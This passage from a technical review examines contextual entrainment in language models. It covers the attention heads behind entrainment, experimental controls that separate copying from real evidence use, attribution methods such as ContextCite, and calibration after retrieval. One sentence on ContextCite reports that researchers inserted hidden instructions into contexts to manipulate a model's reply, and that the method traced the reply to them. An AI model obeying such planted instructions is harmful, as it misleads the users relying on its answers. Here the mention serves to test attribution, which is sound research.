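To find the heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues looked for a set whose removal would reduce it. The model has 1,024 heads, which is far too many to test every combination. Instead, they gave each head an on-off switch and kept the model's parameters fixed while they used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to learn which switches to turn off. They chose the switches to raise the correct answer's logit relative to the context word's, with a penalty for each head switched off. They ran a separate search for each relation and tested the resulting set of heads on facts not used in that search.

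For capital cities, the search selected 36 heads. Without context, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among all possible next tokens. Adding the context moved it up to 38th, and switching off the heads moved it back down to 1,290th. Switching them off only slightly reduced other abilities. When the prompt gave two examples of spelling correction, for instance, the share of new words whose correct spelling was among the top three predictions fell from 94.6 to 91.6 percent.

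The selected heads may do more than cause entrainment, because the search selects for any change that favors the correct answer over the context word. For the inside colors of fruit, the correct answer's logit exceeded the context word's by about 2.4 without context, 1.0 with a related context, and 11.2 after the heads were switched off. Removing entrainment alone should have returned the gap to about 2.4.

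In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on prompts of the form "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They replaced each selected head's output at the answer position with its output from the prompt without the first sentence, which is a gentler change than setting it to zero. This restored 60 percent of the correct answer's lost advantage over the distracting one. The heads therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the effect.

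Researchers also disagree about whether each relation has its own entrainment heads. Niu and colleagues thought so because their searches found a different set for each relation, ranging from 30 to 110 heads. But when they repeated the search for capital cities five times, any two runs shared only 32 to 55 percent of the heads that either had found. That overlap is well above chance, but low enough that finding different sets for two relations is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms. Zheng and Shi searched 19 relations together and selected 80 heads, 75 of which also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. This suggests that the relations share a large core of heads.

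Switching off this shared set did not harm simple factual recall. But in a harder test that required the model to learn invented pairings from the prompt, the share of correct answers among its top ten predictions fell from 66.9 to 61.0 percent. Zheng and Shi warn that a remedy can't suppress all use of context, because systems that answer from documents depend on it.

### From words to sentences

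*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested 26 open models from seven families to see whether whole sentences also become more probable when they appear in the prompt. In one example, the context is "Paris is part of France." and the question is "Which country is Tokyo in?" Liu and Chu measured how probable the Paris sentence was as a reply, with and without it in the prompt.

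In six of the models (the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), factual statements gained an average of 2.02 nats per token, which made each token about 7.5 times as probable. For a six-token sentence, that adds up to about 12 nats, which would make the whole sentence roughly 180,000 times as probable, even though it was never the right answer.

This measure probably combines entrainment with induction. "Paris is" repeats the start of the earlier sentence, so an induction head can raise the probability of "part". The gain therefore measures how easily a model repeats a sentence but doesn't isolate the effect Niu and colleagues found with random words.

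Liu and Chu also searched for the heads responsible. They ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half the searches selected, which made up 2 to 4 percent of each model's heads. Switching these off reduced the average gain from 2.02 to 1.11 nats per token, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Switching off each relation's own set instead reduced the gain to 0.05 nats per token, but it also lowered accuracy on questions without context by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for the shared set.

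Distracting sentences also changed the models' answers. Adding a true statement about another subject lowered average accuracy from 74.1 to 55.9 percent. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.4 to 44.7 percent, but its instruction-trained version fell only from 79.2 to 73.0 percent. In a second test, a distracting sentence lowered accuracy from 77.5 to 60.7 percent. Switching off the shared heads nearly halved the measured entrainment but raised accuracy only to 64.5 percent, recovering less than a quarter of the loss, so distraction probably has other causes as well.

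### The effect of model size

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in two older families of open models. The table shows how much the context raised the context word's logit in the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Context | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million to 13 billion parameters | Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
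| False statement | 9.69 to 2.30 | 4.85 to 2.06 |
| Related fact | 7.06 to 3.90 | 4.78 to 3.69 |
| Irrelevant fact | 3.02 to 4.61 | 2.09 to 2.72 |
| Random word | 0.82 to 1.97 | 1.68 to 2.78 |

Larger models were less affected by false statements and related facts, but more affected by irrelevant facts and random words. The trends roughly follow power laws. In Cerebras-GPT, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the effect of a false statement by about half and raises the effect of a random word by about two-thirds.

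The difference between the correct answer's logit and the context word's shows the same pattern and, unlike raw logits, can be compared across prompts. A false statement shifted this difference toward the false answer by 6.50 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by 1.07 in the largest. For a random word, the shift grew from 0.73 in the smallest model to 2.18 in the largest.

The false statements in this experiment were about the subject of the question, unlike those of Niu and colleagues. Before asking for the capital of Germany, the prompt might state that it is Munich. A larger model is more likely to have learned that the answer is Berlin, and this can compete with the false statement. The random word "Calculator" doesn't contradict anything the model has learned. This fits the explanation in *Better and Worse with Scale* that copying and the ability to filter out false claims both grow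 with model size, but only filtering depends on meaning.

Liu and Chu found a different pattern for whole sentences. On opinion statements, the gain in the Qwen3 family fell from 3.91 nats per token at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Each token became about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and still about 29 times as probable in the larger one. The gain also fell with model size for true factual statements. It rose slightly only for false statements about the subject of the question.

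The two studies therefore disagree about both irrelevant and false contexts. One possible explanation is the starting probability, which is the probability a model assigns to a sentence without context. Larger models predict ordinary sentences better without context, which leaves less room for a gain. They may also assign a lower starting probability to a false sentence such as "Tokyo is part of France", which leaves more room. If so, the trend in the gain may not reflect how likely a model is to repeat the sentence. Liu and Chu don't test this explanation. Their largest model has 72 billion parameters, so the trends may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

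Liu and Chu's larger models also showed bigger probability gains for sentences that were not in the prompt. An opinion on one topic raised the probability of opinion statements on other topics, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 nats per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu think larger models are better at picking up topic and style. An answer can therefore gain probability by resembling the passage without repeating it.

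### When the evidence quotes the answer

Most supporting passages contain the answer they support, so entrainment can account for part of the gain. Suppose the Ludlow question follows the sentence "The Teme and the Lugg are both good rivers for grayling." This sentence doesn't mention Ludlow, but "Teme" would probably still become more likely.

The effect can be large when measured as a likelihood gain. A tenfold rise in probability, typical of random words in Llama 3.1 8B, is a gain of 2.3 nats. In the earlier worked example, a supporting passage raised an answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.76, a gain of 2.03 nats. Random words start at much lower probabilities, so a similar gain adds much less to their probability. But when an answer starts out very improbable, a gain of this size is weak evidence that the model used the passage.

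The size of the boost varies widely, so it is uncertain for an answer that starts at a probability of 0.10. Random words in Llama 3.1 8B gained about 4 in their logits. If "Teme" gained the same amount and every other logit stayed fixed, its probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.86 even if the context didn't support it. With related contexts, the wrong continent gained 3.7 in questions about landmarks, but the wrong color gained only 0.6 in questions about the outsides of fruit, though both started at a probability of about 0.009. An experimenter therefore can't subtract a standard amount for entrainment and needs a control passage for each question.

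Some copying is appropriate. To answer from the sentence about Ludlow's bridge, a model has to raise the probability of "Teme", a word in that sentence, and a person would copy the name too. Copying is proper use of evidence when the model selects the word because of the passage's information about the question, rather than raising the probability of every river name in the passage.

There is some evidence that models process interference from irrelevant text partly separately from useful evidence. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle layers with outputs from a run without context. This restored 41 to 90 percent of the logit that the correct answer had lost to irrelevant text, but it also removed 45 to 87 percent of the gain from a helpful passage. They then chose about ten heads per model, excluding those that retrieve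 answers from passages, and stopped them from attending to the context. On average, this recovered 57 percent of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and kept most of the benefit of helpful passages. They selected these heads because they weakened the correct answer, not because they copied words from the context, so the result shows that some interference can be separated from evidence use but doesn't show this for entrainment as a whole.

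Context can also help without containing the answer. In an example from Niu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" or "football". When a sentence about the main language of Russia came first, its top answers included "Spanish". The added sentence gives no evidence about Argentina, but it shows that the next word should name an actual language.

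In this set of language questions, related facts raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.23 to 0.56. Irrelevant facts raised it by the same amount, while random words lowered it slightly. Any plain factual sentence may have been enough to show that the answer should be factual. For currency questions, only related facts helped, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.19 to 0.51. Neither entrainment nor support for the answer explains these gains. A clearer question, such as "What is the main language of Argentina?", would probably reduce them.

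## Separating use of the evidence from copying

With most question sets, an experimenter can't tell whether a model used a passage or just repeated its words, because the passage contains the answer. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) compared reference answers with their passages in three question sets. The passages contained 60 percent of the answers' tokens in PubMedQA, a biomedical set, and 98 and 99 percent in the other two. To detect use of the evidence, the experimenter has to change the passage's meaning while keeping its words, or keep the answer's words out of the passage.

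The table applies both approaches to the question "Which river runs through Ludlow?" Tenbury, on the Teme, and Bewdley, on the Severn, are nearby towns.

| Passage | If the model only copies words | If the model uses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Support: "Tenbury has a church, and the Teme runs through Ludlow." | Teme rises | Teme rises |
| Mention control: "Ludlow has a church, and the Teme runs through Tenbury." | Teme rises as much | Teme changes little |
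| Rival answer: "The Teme runs through Bewdley, and the Severn runs through Ludlow." | Both rivers rise | Severn rises, Teme falls |
| Denial: "The Teme does not run through Ludlow." | Teme rises | Teme falls |
| Implied answer: "Ludlow is on the same river as Tenbury." | Teme doesn't change | Teme rises |

The tests below are in order, roughly, from least to most work. A mention control takes one extra passage and one extra run per question, while removing sentences can take dozens of runs.

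### A passage that only mentions the answer

A *mention control* is a passage that contains the answer's words but doesn't support the answer. In the table, the control and the supporting passage consist of exactly the same words, with "Teme" in the same position. Contextual entrainment, the general increase in the likelihood of words that appear in the prompt, should therefore be about equal in both, so it can't easily explain a difference in the answer's likelihood.

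A model could still pass this test without understanding much. The phrase "runs through Ludlow" appears in the question, and only the supporting passage has "Teme" directly before it, so a model could find the repeated phrase and pick the nearest name. A control can also support the answer by accident. Someone who knows that Tenbury is close to Ludlow might take the control as a weak reason to guess the Teme.

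The control has to mention the answer as many times as the supporting passage does, even when the wording varies. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that when no passage disagreed, models favored several paraphrases of the same evidence over evidence from distinct sources. But repeated reports can add evidence if they aren't copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculated their value in a simplified setting where each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies. If the supporting passage repeats the answer by quoting several witnesses, matching the number of mentions won't isolate copying, because the extra witnesses also strengthen the evidence.

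### Splitting the gain

Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −3.0 with no context, −1.8 with a mention control, which contains the answer but doesn't support it, and −0.2 with supporting evidence. The evidence raises the log-probability by 2.8 nats. The control raises it by 1.2 nats, so the remaining 1.6 nats are an estimate of evidence use.

This split assumes that the two effects add, so that mentioning the answer adds 1.2 nats whether or not the passage supports it. The assumption fails when the log-probability is already near its maximum of 0. For example, if a passage that implies the answer without naming it gives a log-probability of −0.4, naming the answer can add at most 0.4 nats.

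| | Answer not mentioned | Answer mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No support | −3.0 | −1.8 |
| Support | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The mention alone adds 1.2 nats and the evidence alone adds 2.6, but together they add only 2.8, less than the sum of 3.8. The evidence raises the answer's log-probability to −0.4, which leaves little room for the mention to add more, and it adds only 0.2. Evidence use therefore adds 1.6 nats if the experimenter counts the mention first and 2.6 if the evidence comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 2.1 for the evidence and 0.7 for the mention, but this split is a convention rather than a finding about the model. Reporting all four scores is safer, although evidence that states the answer may also differ in strength from evidence that only implies it.

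The share of the effect attributed to copying also depends on the scale, so a figure such as "43 percent of the effect is copying" means little without the scale. The log-probabilities −3.0, −1.8 and −0.2 correspond to probabilities of 0.05, 0.17 and 0.82. The mention accounts for 43 percent of the rise in nats, 30 percent of the rise in log-odds and 15 percent of the rise in probability.

A poorly matched control can distort the result more than either problem. If the supporting passage names the answer twice and the control names it once, some of the 1.6 nats credited to evidence comes from copying. If a better control scored −1.2, the split would be 1.8 nats for the mention and 1.0 for the evidence. A control that lists several other rivers can also lead to overestimating the effect of evidence, because those names compete with the answer and lower its score. A control that accidentally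 supports the answer leads to underestimating the effect.

A mention control may not be able to remove all of the effect of copying. Niu and colleagues found that the meaning of a context affects how much the probability of its words increases. If a relevant passage strengthens copying, an irrelevant control won't capture the extra copying, which will then be counted as evidence use in the split.

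### Changing what the passage claims

Naming a rival answer as often as the right one avoids some of these problems, because both versions of the passage are then relevant. The experimenter writes one version in which the Teme runs through Ludlow and the Severn through Bewdley, and another with the towns swapped. Each river appears once, in the same place, in both versions. Suppose the log-odds of the Teme over the Severn are 3 in the original version and −1 after the swap. The midpoint, 1, reflects the model's existing preference for the Teme, including any advantage from its position in the sentence. The claim itself moves the log-odds by 2 in either direction from that midpoint.

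*RAG-Stress* (2026) uses a design of this kind, changing only the key assertion between versions and keeping the other documents and their order fixed. It also compares an instruction to treat the documents as the main source of truth with an instruction to prefer the model's own knowledge when the documents conflict with well-known facts. This helps to distinguish a model that fails to use the passage from one that disregards it because of its instructions.

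The test can mislead if the rival is much less plausible than the right answer. Kawada and Kellis gave models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most frequent wrong answer in 65 percent of trials, but accepted matched wrong answers in only 6 percent. All nine models tested differed in the same direction. An experimenter who chose an implausible rival might conclude that a model resists false passages, when it would have followed a passage with a more plausible error.

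A stricter test keeps the claims the same and changes only the reasons for believing them. In the benchmark from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), two sources support different answers, and the experimenters swap the sources' records of past accuracy. Both answers appear in both versions, and each keeps the same source, so copying can't easily explain a change in the model's answer. The table shows results from the benchmark's most tightly controlled scenarios.

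| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal is some of the best evidence that a recent model can use the meaning of a context and not only its words, although it comes from the model's choices rather than from token probabilities. Qwen3.8-27B's zero effect is harder to interpret. The model could clearly read the scenarios, because it identified the better source when asked and answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled the matter. But the sources' records didn't affect its choice. Such a null result may also depend on the prompt. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen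 models, adding a principle for weighing sources to an organized list of the evidence increased the effect by 39 and 47 points.

A context that denies the answer should separate copying from evidence use more sharply than any of these, because copying should raise the answer's likelihood and evidence use should lower it. If "The Teme does not run through Ludlow" makes "Teme" less likely than it was without context, the model has used more than the word. A rise in likelihood is much weaker evidence of copying, because many models handle negation badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted words such as "not" and "never" into questions that models had answered correctly. The models gave the same answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, such as "Madrid" when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 percent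 of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent. Open models repeated the answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

Yoon and colleagues negated questions, so these rates may not apply to negated passages. But the rates do show that a model could fail on a denial and still use positive evidence well. Inside the open models, negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer and promoted a favored alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". A rise in the Severn's probability after a denial about the Teme might therefore reflect the model's general preference for that answer rather than anything in the passage. This suggests that the change in the Teme's own log-probability is the better measure.

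### Evidence that never states the answer

Implied evidence is a strong test because a model can't copy "Teme" from a passage that doesn't contain it. But such evidence takes more work to write and depends on knowledge the passage doesn't supply. A model can infer the Teme from "Ludlow is on the same river as Tenbury" only if it knows which river runs through Tenbury. The experimenter should test that knowledge separately, or a gap in it will look like a failure to use the evidence.

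A rise can also come from memory, because the passage may make it easier for the model to recall something it learned about Ludlow in training. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) took facts from models' written reasoning, removed those that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the model as context with reasoning turned off. The remaining facts helped considerably more than dummy text. The filter removed only explicit links, so the answer's words could still have appeared in other facts, but the result fits the idea that related information makes an answer easier to recall. A matched passage helps here too. If "Ludlow is on the same river as Bewdley" makes the Severn a more likely answer, a general reminder about Ludlow can't explain the difference.

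Several recent tests use little shared wording, but they don't all remove the same overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text. The sentence might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" The question and the sentence share almost no words, so a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. This prevents the model from finding the sentence by matching words in the question, but entrainment could still make "Yuki" more likely because the name appears in the text.

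Removing that overlap makes the task much harder for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that, with 4,000 tokens of context, Qwen2.5-7B got 36.7 percent right on NoLiMa and 86.4 percent on QA-1, an ordinary question-answering task. With 32,000 tokens, its scores fell to 17.2 and 77.0 percent. The tasks differ in other ways, so word overlap may not account for the whole gap. The drop on NoLiMa also suggests that part of the difficulty is finding the sentence rather than drawing the inference.

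*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa so that models must cite the sentences they rely on. One version adds a second sentence that supplies the connecting fact, and another makes that fact false. For example, the second sentence might place the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, in Leipzig. A model that then named Yuki as the person who had been to Leipzig would have to be combining this sentence with the one linking Yuki to the opera house. The false version tests evidence use better than the original benchmark does, because prior knowledge can't supply the connecting fact.

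Translation is another way to reduce overlap. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), models read an article in one language and answer questions about it in English. For the baseline, they answer without the article. This works best for answers whose form changes between languages, because a date or a name such as "Teme" may look the same in both.

Any measure based on one passage can undervalue evidence that takes several steps to use. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a search agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. For one question, the agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, described as having passed bills on global warming. It first found a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. It then searched for her name and found the answer. The first passage would appear useless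 if scored on its own.

The researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. Across 23,322 deletions, how much removing a document hurt the search had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much that document alone helped a model answer the question. About 36 percent of the documents helped the search but didn't help the model that saw only that document. Some of these effects may be small or accidental, because removing any text can send an agent down a different path, and the median deletion made no difference. Still, the Hawaii example shows why measuring the likelihood gain from one passage can miss useful evidence. The agent in that example used the passage by copying a name into its next search, so copying and using evidence can be the same act.

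### Option letters and invented names

A model that must answer with an option letter, such as "C" for the Teme, can't simply copy a word from the passage. Zhuang and colleagues' models answered this way, and their probabilities fell sharply when supporting text was removed. But a model could still copy indirectly, by choosing option C because it shares a word with the passage, regardless of what the passage claims.

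When the options are labeled with letters, a model may be biased toward a certain letter or position. The experimenter should therefore shuffle the options and average over the orders, which multiplies the number of runs. Because of this possible bias, Zhang and colleagues scored the underlying answer rather than its displayed position. Letters are more informative when combined with a rival answer, because the passage then contains the words of at least two options.

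Invented names rule out a different explanation, that the passage only cued a fact learned in training. "The Ossel runs through Brackwen" can't cue a real fact if neither name exists. Such items take more work to create, because the experimenter has to check that the names are new to the model, that the answers split into a similar number of tokens, and that no name suggests its answer, as a place called Ossel Bridge would suggest the river Ossel.

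Invented names make copying easier because the model has no prior knowledge that favors a different answer. If a passage names only one invented river, the model has a single obvious candidate, so a large gain in the answer's likelihood is weak evidence of understanding. The passage should name at least two rivers. Results on invented names may also overstate how readily a model follows evidence about familiar subjects, since Du and colleagues found that contexts changed answers about invented names more than answers about real ones.

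### The overlap studies of RETRO

A researcher can also sort the tokens of ordinary text by whether they appear in the retrieved passages, instead of writing controls. The main examples come from RETRO, an early model built to predict text with the help of a huge database, which was introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch et al., 2021). RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from the database, along with the text that followed them, and uses these to predict the next chunk.

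Retrieval improved RETRO's predictions by a similar amount at model sizes from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. To test whether this gain came only from copying, Borgeaud and colleagues looked at chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with their closest matches in the database, and found that retrieval still helped. They concluded that RETRO both copied text and extracted more general knowledge from what it retrieved.

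Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) challenged that conclusion in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. A chunk with no eight-token match can still contain many shorter matches, so they measured overlap separately for each token. They counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that token, also appeared in a retrieved chunk. If the text read "along the river Teme" and the retrieved chunk contained "near the river Teme", then "Teme" would have an overlap of three, treating each word as one token. A token that didn't appear in the retrieved text had an overlap of zero.

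Their version of RETRO had 425 million parameters. Retrieval cut its *loss*, the average negative log-probability per token, by 11 percent overall, with reductions of 42 percent on computer code and 3 percent on Wikipedia. The reduction came almost entirely from overlapping tokens, and even short overlaps helped. Tokens with no overlap became slightly harder to predict on average with retrieval.

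This result is strong evidence that the eight-token filter didn't rule out copying, but weaker evidence that RETRO ignored meaning. If a retrieved chunk contained the fact that the Teme runs through Ludlow, and this helped the model predict "Teme" in another sentence about Ludlow, the token would count as overlapping even though the model had used the information properly. Overlap analysis can show that a model gained little from passages without the next word, but not why it gained from passages that contained it.

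The model was also small, and its dataset had about 2.5 percent as many tokens as Borgeaud and colleagues'. A smaller database should contain fewer passages that are relevant but worded differently. Norlund and colleagues argue that size shouldn't change their conclusion, because Borgeaud and colleagues found a roughly constant gain across model sizes. But even if the total gain is constant, a larger model might get less of it from overlapping text and more from the meaning of the passages. RETRO also processed retrieved passages through added layers, while most current systems put them directly in the prompt, so neither study establishes how today's models use retrieved text.

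A follow-up, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues, 2023), compared two predictors of how much retrieval helped with each chunk. The gain had a correlation of 0.494 with word overlap between the chunk and the retrieved text, and 0.328 with similarity of meaning, as measured by a separate neural network. The researchers then changed how the model, now listed at about 630 million parameters, found its passages. Its perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with retrieval by meaning, and 8.95 with retrieval by matching words, using a standard method called BM25. The two retrieval methods therefore gave average gains of 0.25 and 0.45 nats per token. The experiment supports the correlations by changing the retrieval method directly, but it tested only the prediction of ordinary text, where repeated phrases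 are common, and not question answering.

Later work found a similar pattern in models built to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate copying component. These models' advantage over ordinary models mostly grew with the probability they assigned to copying, as expected from their design.

Copying isn't necessarily a fault. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) checked sentences in long answers against the retrieved passages. For Qwen3.5-9B on one question set, the passages did not support 4.2 percent of copied sentences, compared with 15.3 percent of those the model wrote itself. A copied sentence can still be irrelevant to the question. On long multi-step arithmetic problems, *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that accuracy fell as models repeated more of the context word for word, even in Claude Opus 4.5. Harder problems may cause both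 more copying and more errors, so this doesn't show that copying caused the errors.

### Removing sentences from the context

Removing sentences is useful when an experimenter doesn't know which part of a long context matters. The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, deletes each sentence in turn and records how far the answer's log-probability falls, so a context with 100 sentences needs 100 extra runs.

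Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite* (2024), reduced the number of runs by removing many sentences at once:

1. Take the model's original answer and split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half, and compute the probability of the same answer.
3. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds from which sentences were present.

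The fitted equation is:

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that sentence adds. The method uses log-odds rather than probabilities because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model. It also uses LASSO, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero. This works because answers usually depend on few sentences. For 95 percent of the statements that Llama 3 8B made on Natural Questions, at most six sentences each changed the statement's probability by a factor of two when removed on its own, though the contexts averaged about 100 sentences.

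In one example, Llama 3 8B described the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. After 32 random removals, two sentences about temperature had weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They checked whether removing the highest-weighted sentences lowered the log-probability of a statement, and whether the weights predicted the effect of new random removals. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well in Llama 3 8B but poorly in Phi-3-mini, so it isn't a reliable substitute. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) later improved on ContextCite in a similar test. Removing the three segments its method selected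 lowered the average log-likelihood per token by 0.92, compared with 0.80 for ContextCite's selections and 0.11 for random ones.

These tests show that the weights predict the effects of removal, but not that they reveal whether the model took an answer from the context or remembered it. When *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this on six models, leave-one-out had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the whole context did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, with 64 removals per claim, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B.

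Repeated information is one likely reason. Suppose two sentences each say that the Teme runs through Ludlow, and the log-odds of "Teme" are 3 if either is present and −2 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of 0, because the other copy always remains. Random removal gives each a weight of 2.5 before LASSO shrinks it, because the log-odds are always 3 when that sentence is present and average 0.5 when it is missing. With four copies, that weight falls to about 0.6, even though the answer depends on the context just as much. If the model already assigns the answer a high probability without the context, every weight can be close to zero.

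Such repetition is common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions, each with 15 candidate passages. For 102 of the questions, at least two passages supported the same fact. Removing every copy together avoids the problem but requires finding them all first.

Converting the scores to shares can hide how small the effects are. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends a leave-one-out method by dividing the positive effects of removal into shares that add up to 1. It labels any segment with at least an equal share as a source of the answer. If any removal lowers the log-probability, even by 0.001 nats, at least one segment will reach that level. A threshold on the size of the effect would prevent this.

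### Why a high weight doesn't show understanding

A high weight means that the answer's probability depends on a sentence, but not that the sentence supports the answer or that the model interpreted it correctly. "The Teme and the Lugg are both good rivers for grayling" could have a high weight just because it contains "Teme", and so could a sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it lets a user find the text that led to an error. They inserted hidden instructions into contexts to manipulate the model's reply, and ContextCite gave the inserted text the highest weight more than 95 percent of the time, even though that text was not evidence for the reply.

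They distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies what caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies what supports it. A source can also support a statement without receiving a high contributive weight. If a context gives a person's birth year and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence may have no high-weight source, because the model can work out the age from its own previous sentence, which stays in place when the context changes.

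Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, one sentence is about John in Boston, the next is about Charlie in New York, and in a third, "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the measured effect includes both the loss of information about Charlie and a new claim about John.

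Replacing a high-weight sentence is often more informative than deleting it. If the answer's probability stays high when a mention control replaces the sentence, the model was probably relying on the word. If the probability falls, the model was using something about how the words were arranged. Substituting a version of the sentence with a rival answer can then test whether the probability follows the claim.

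## Whether confidence after reading evidence matches accuracy

Evidence that raises a model's confidence can improve or worsen its calibration, depending on how accuracy changes. In this invented example, a model answers the same 100 questions three times and is equally confident in every answer within a run.

| Passages | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
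| None | 0.60 | 45 | 0.15 | 0.270 |
| Supporting | 0.90 | 88 | 0.02 | 0.106 |
| False | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.570 |

Supporting and false passages both raised confidence by 0.30. Accuracy rose by even more with supporting passages, which almost closed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it fell with false passages, which made the gap four times as large.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. It answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly with no document, 88.8 percent with a correct document and 57.9 percent with an irrelevant one. Accuracy fell to 35.8 percent when another language model had replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one. To stay calibrated, the model would have to be about half as confident after reading a false document as with no document. But token probability and sampling agreement are often about as high after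 false passages as after true ones.

### Mixing supporting and irrelevant passages

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, varied how many passages in a prompt supported the answer. They tested open models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones. They chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning, which made them hard to dismiss.

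The study measured confidence in nine ways. Four used the confidence the model stated, and varied whether it gave its answer and confidence in one reply or two, and whether it offered one guess or five. Three used the agreement among 16 sampled replies, and two used a numerical comparison of how similar the replies were. The table gives the Brier scores for the English questions. Lower scores are better.

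| Measure | No passage | 10 irrelevant | 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 5 supporting, 5 irrelevant | 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one reply, one guess | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Stated, one reply, five guesses | 0.253 | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.160 | 0.179 |
| Stated, two replies, one guess | 0.339 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| Stated, two replies, five guesses | 0.225 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.124 | 0.178 |
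| Share giving the top answer | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Top answer's lead over the second | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.041 | 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Similarity, first version | 0.202 | 0.232 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.260 |
| Similarity, second version | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.292 | 0.275 | 0.262 |

When confidence was measured by ordinary sampling agreement (the share of samples giving the top answer), ten irrelevant passages raised the score from 0.127 to 0.192. Replacing one of them with a supporting passage cut the score to 0.026, and adding ten more irrelevant passages hardly changed it. On the Chinese questions, the score was 0.250 with no passage, 0.261 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.078 with one supporting and nine irrelevant passages, but it unexpectedly rose to 0.150 with five supporting and five irrelevant passages.

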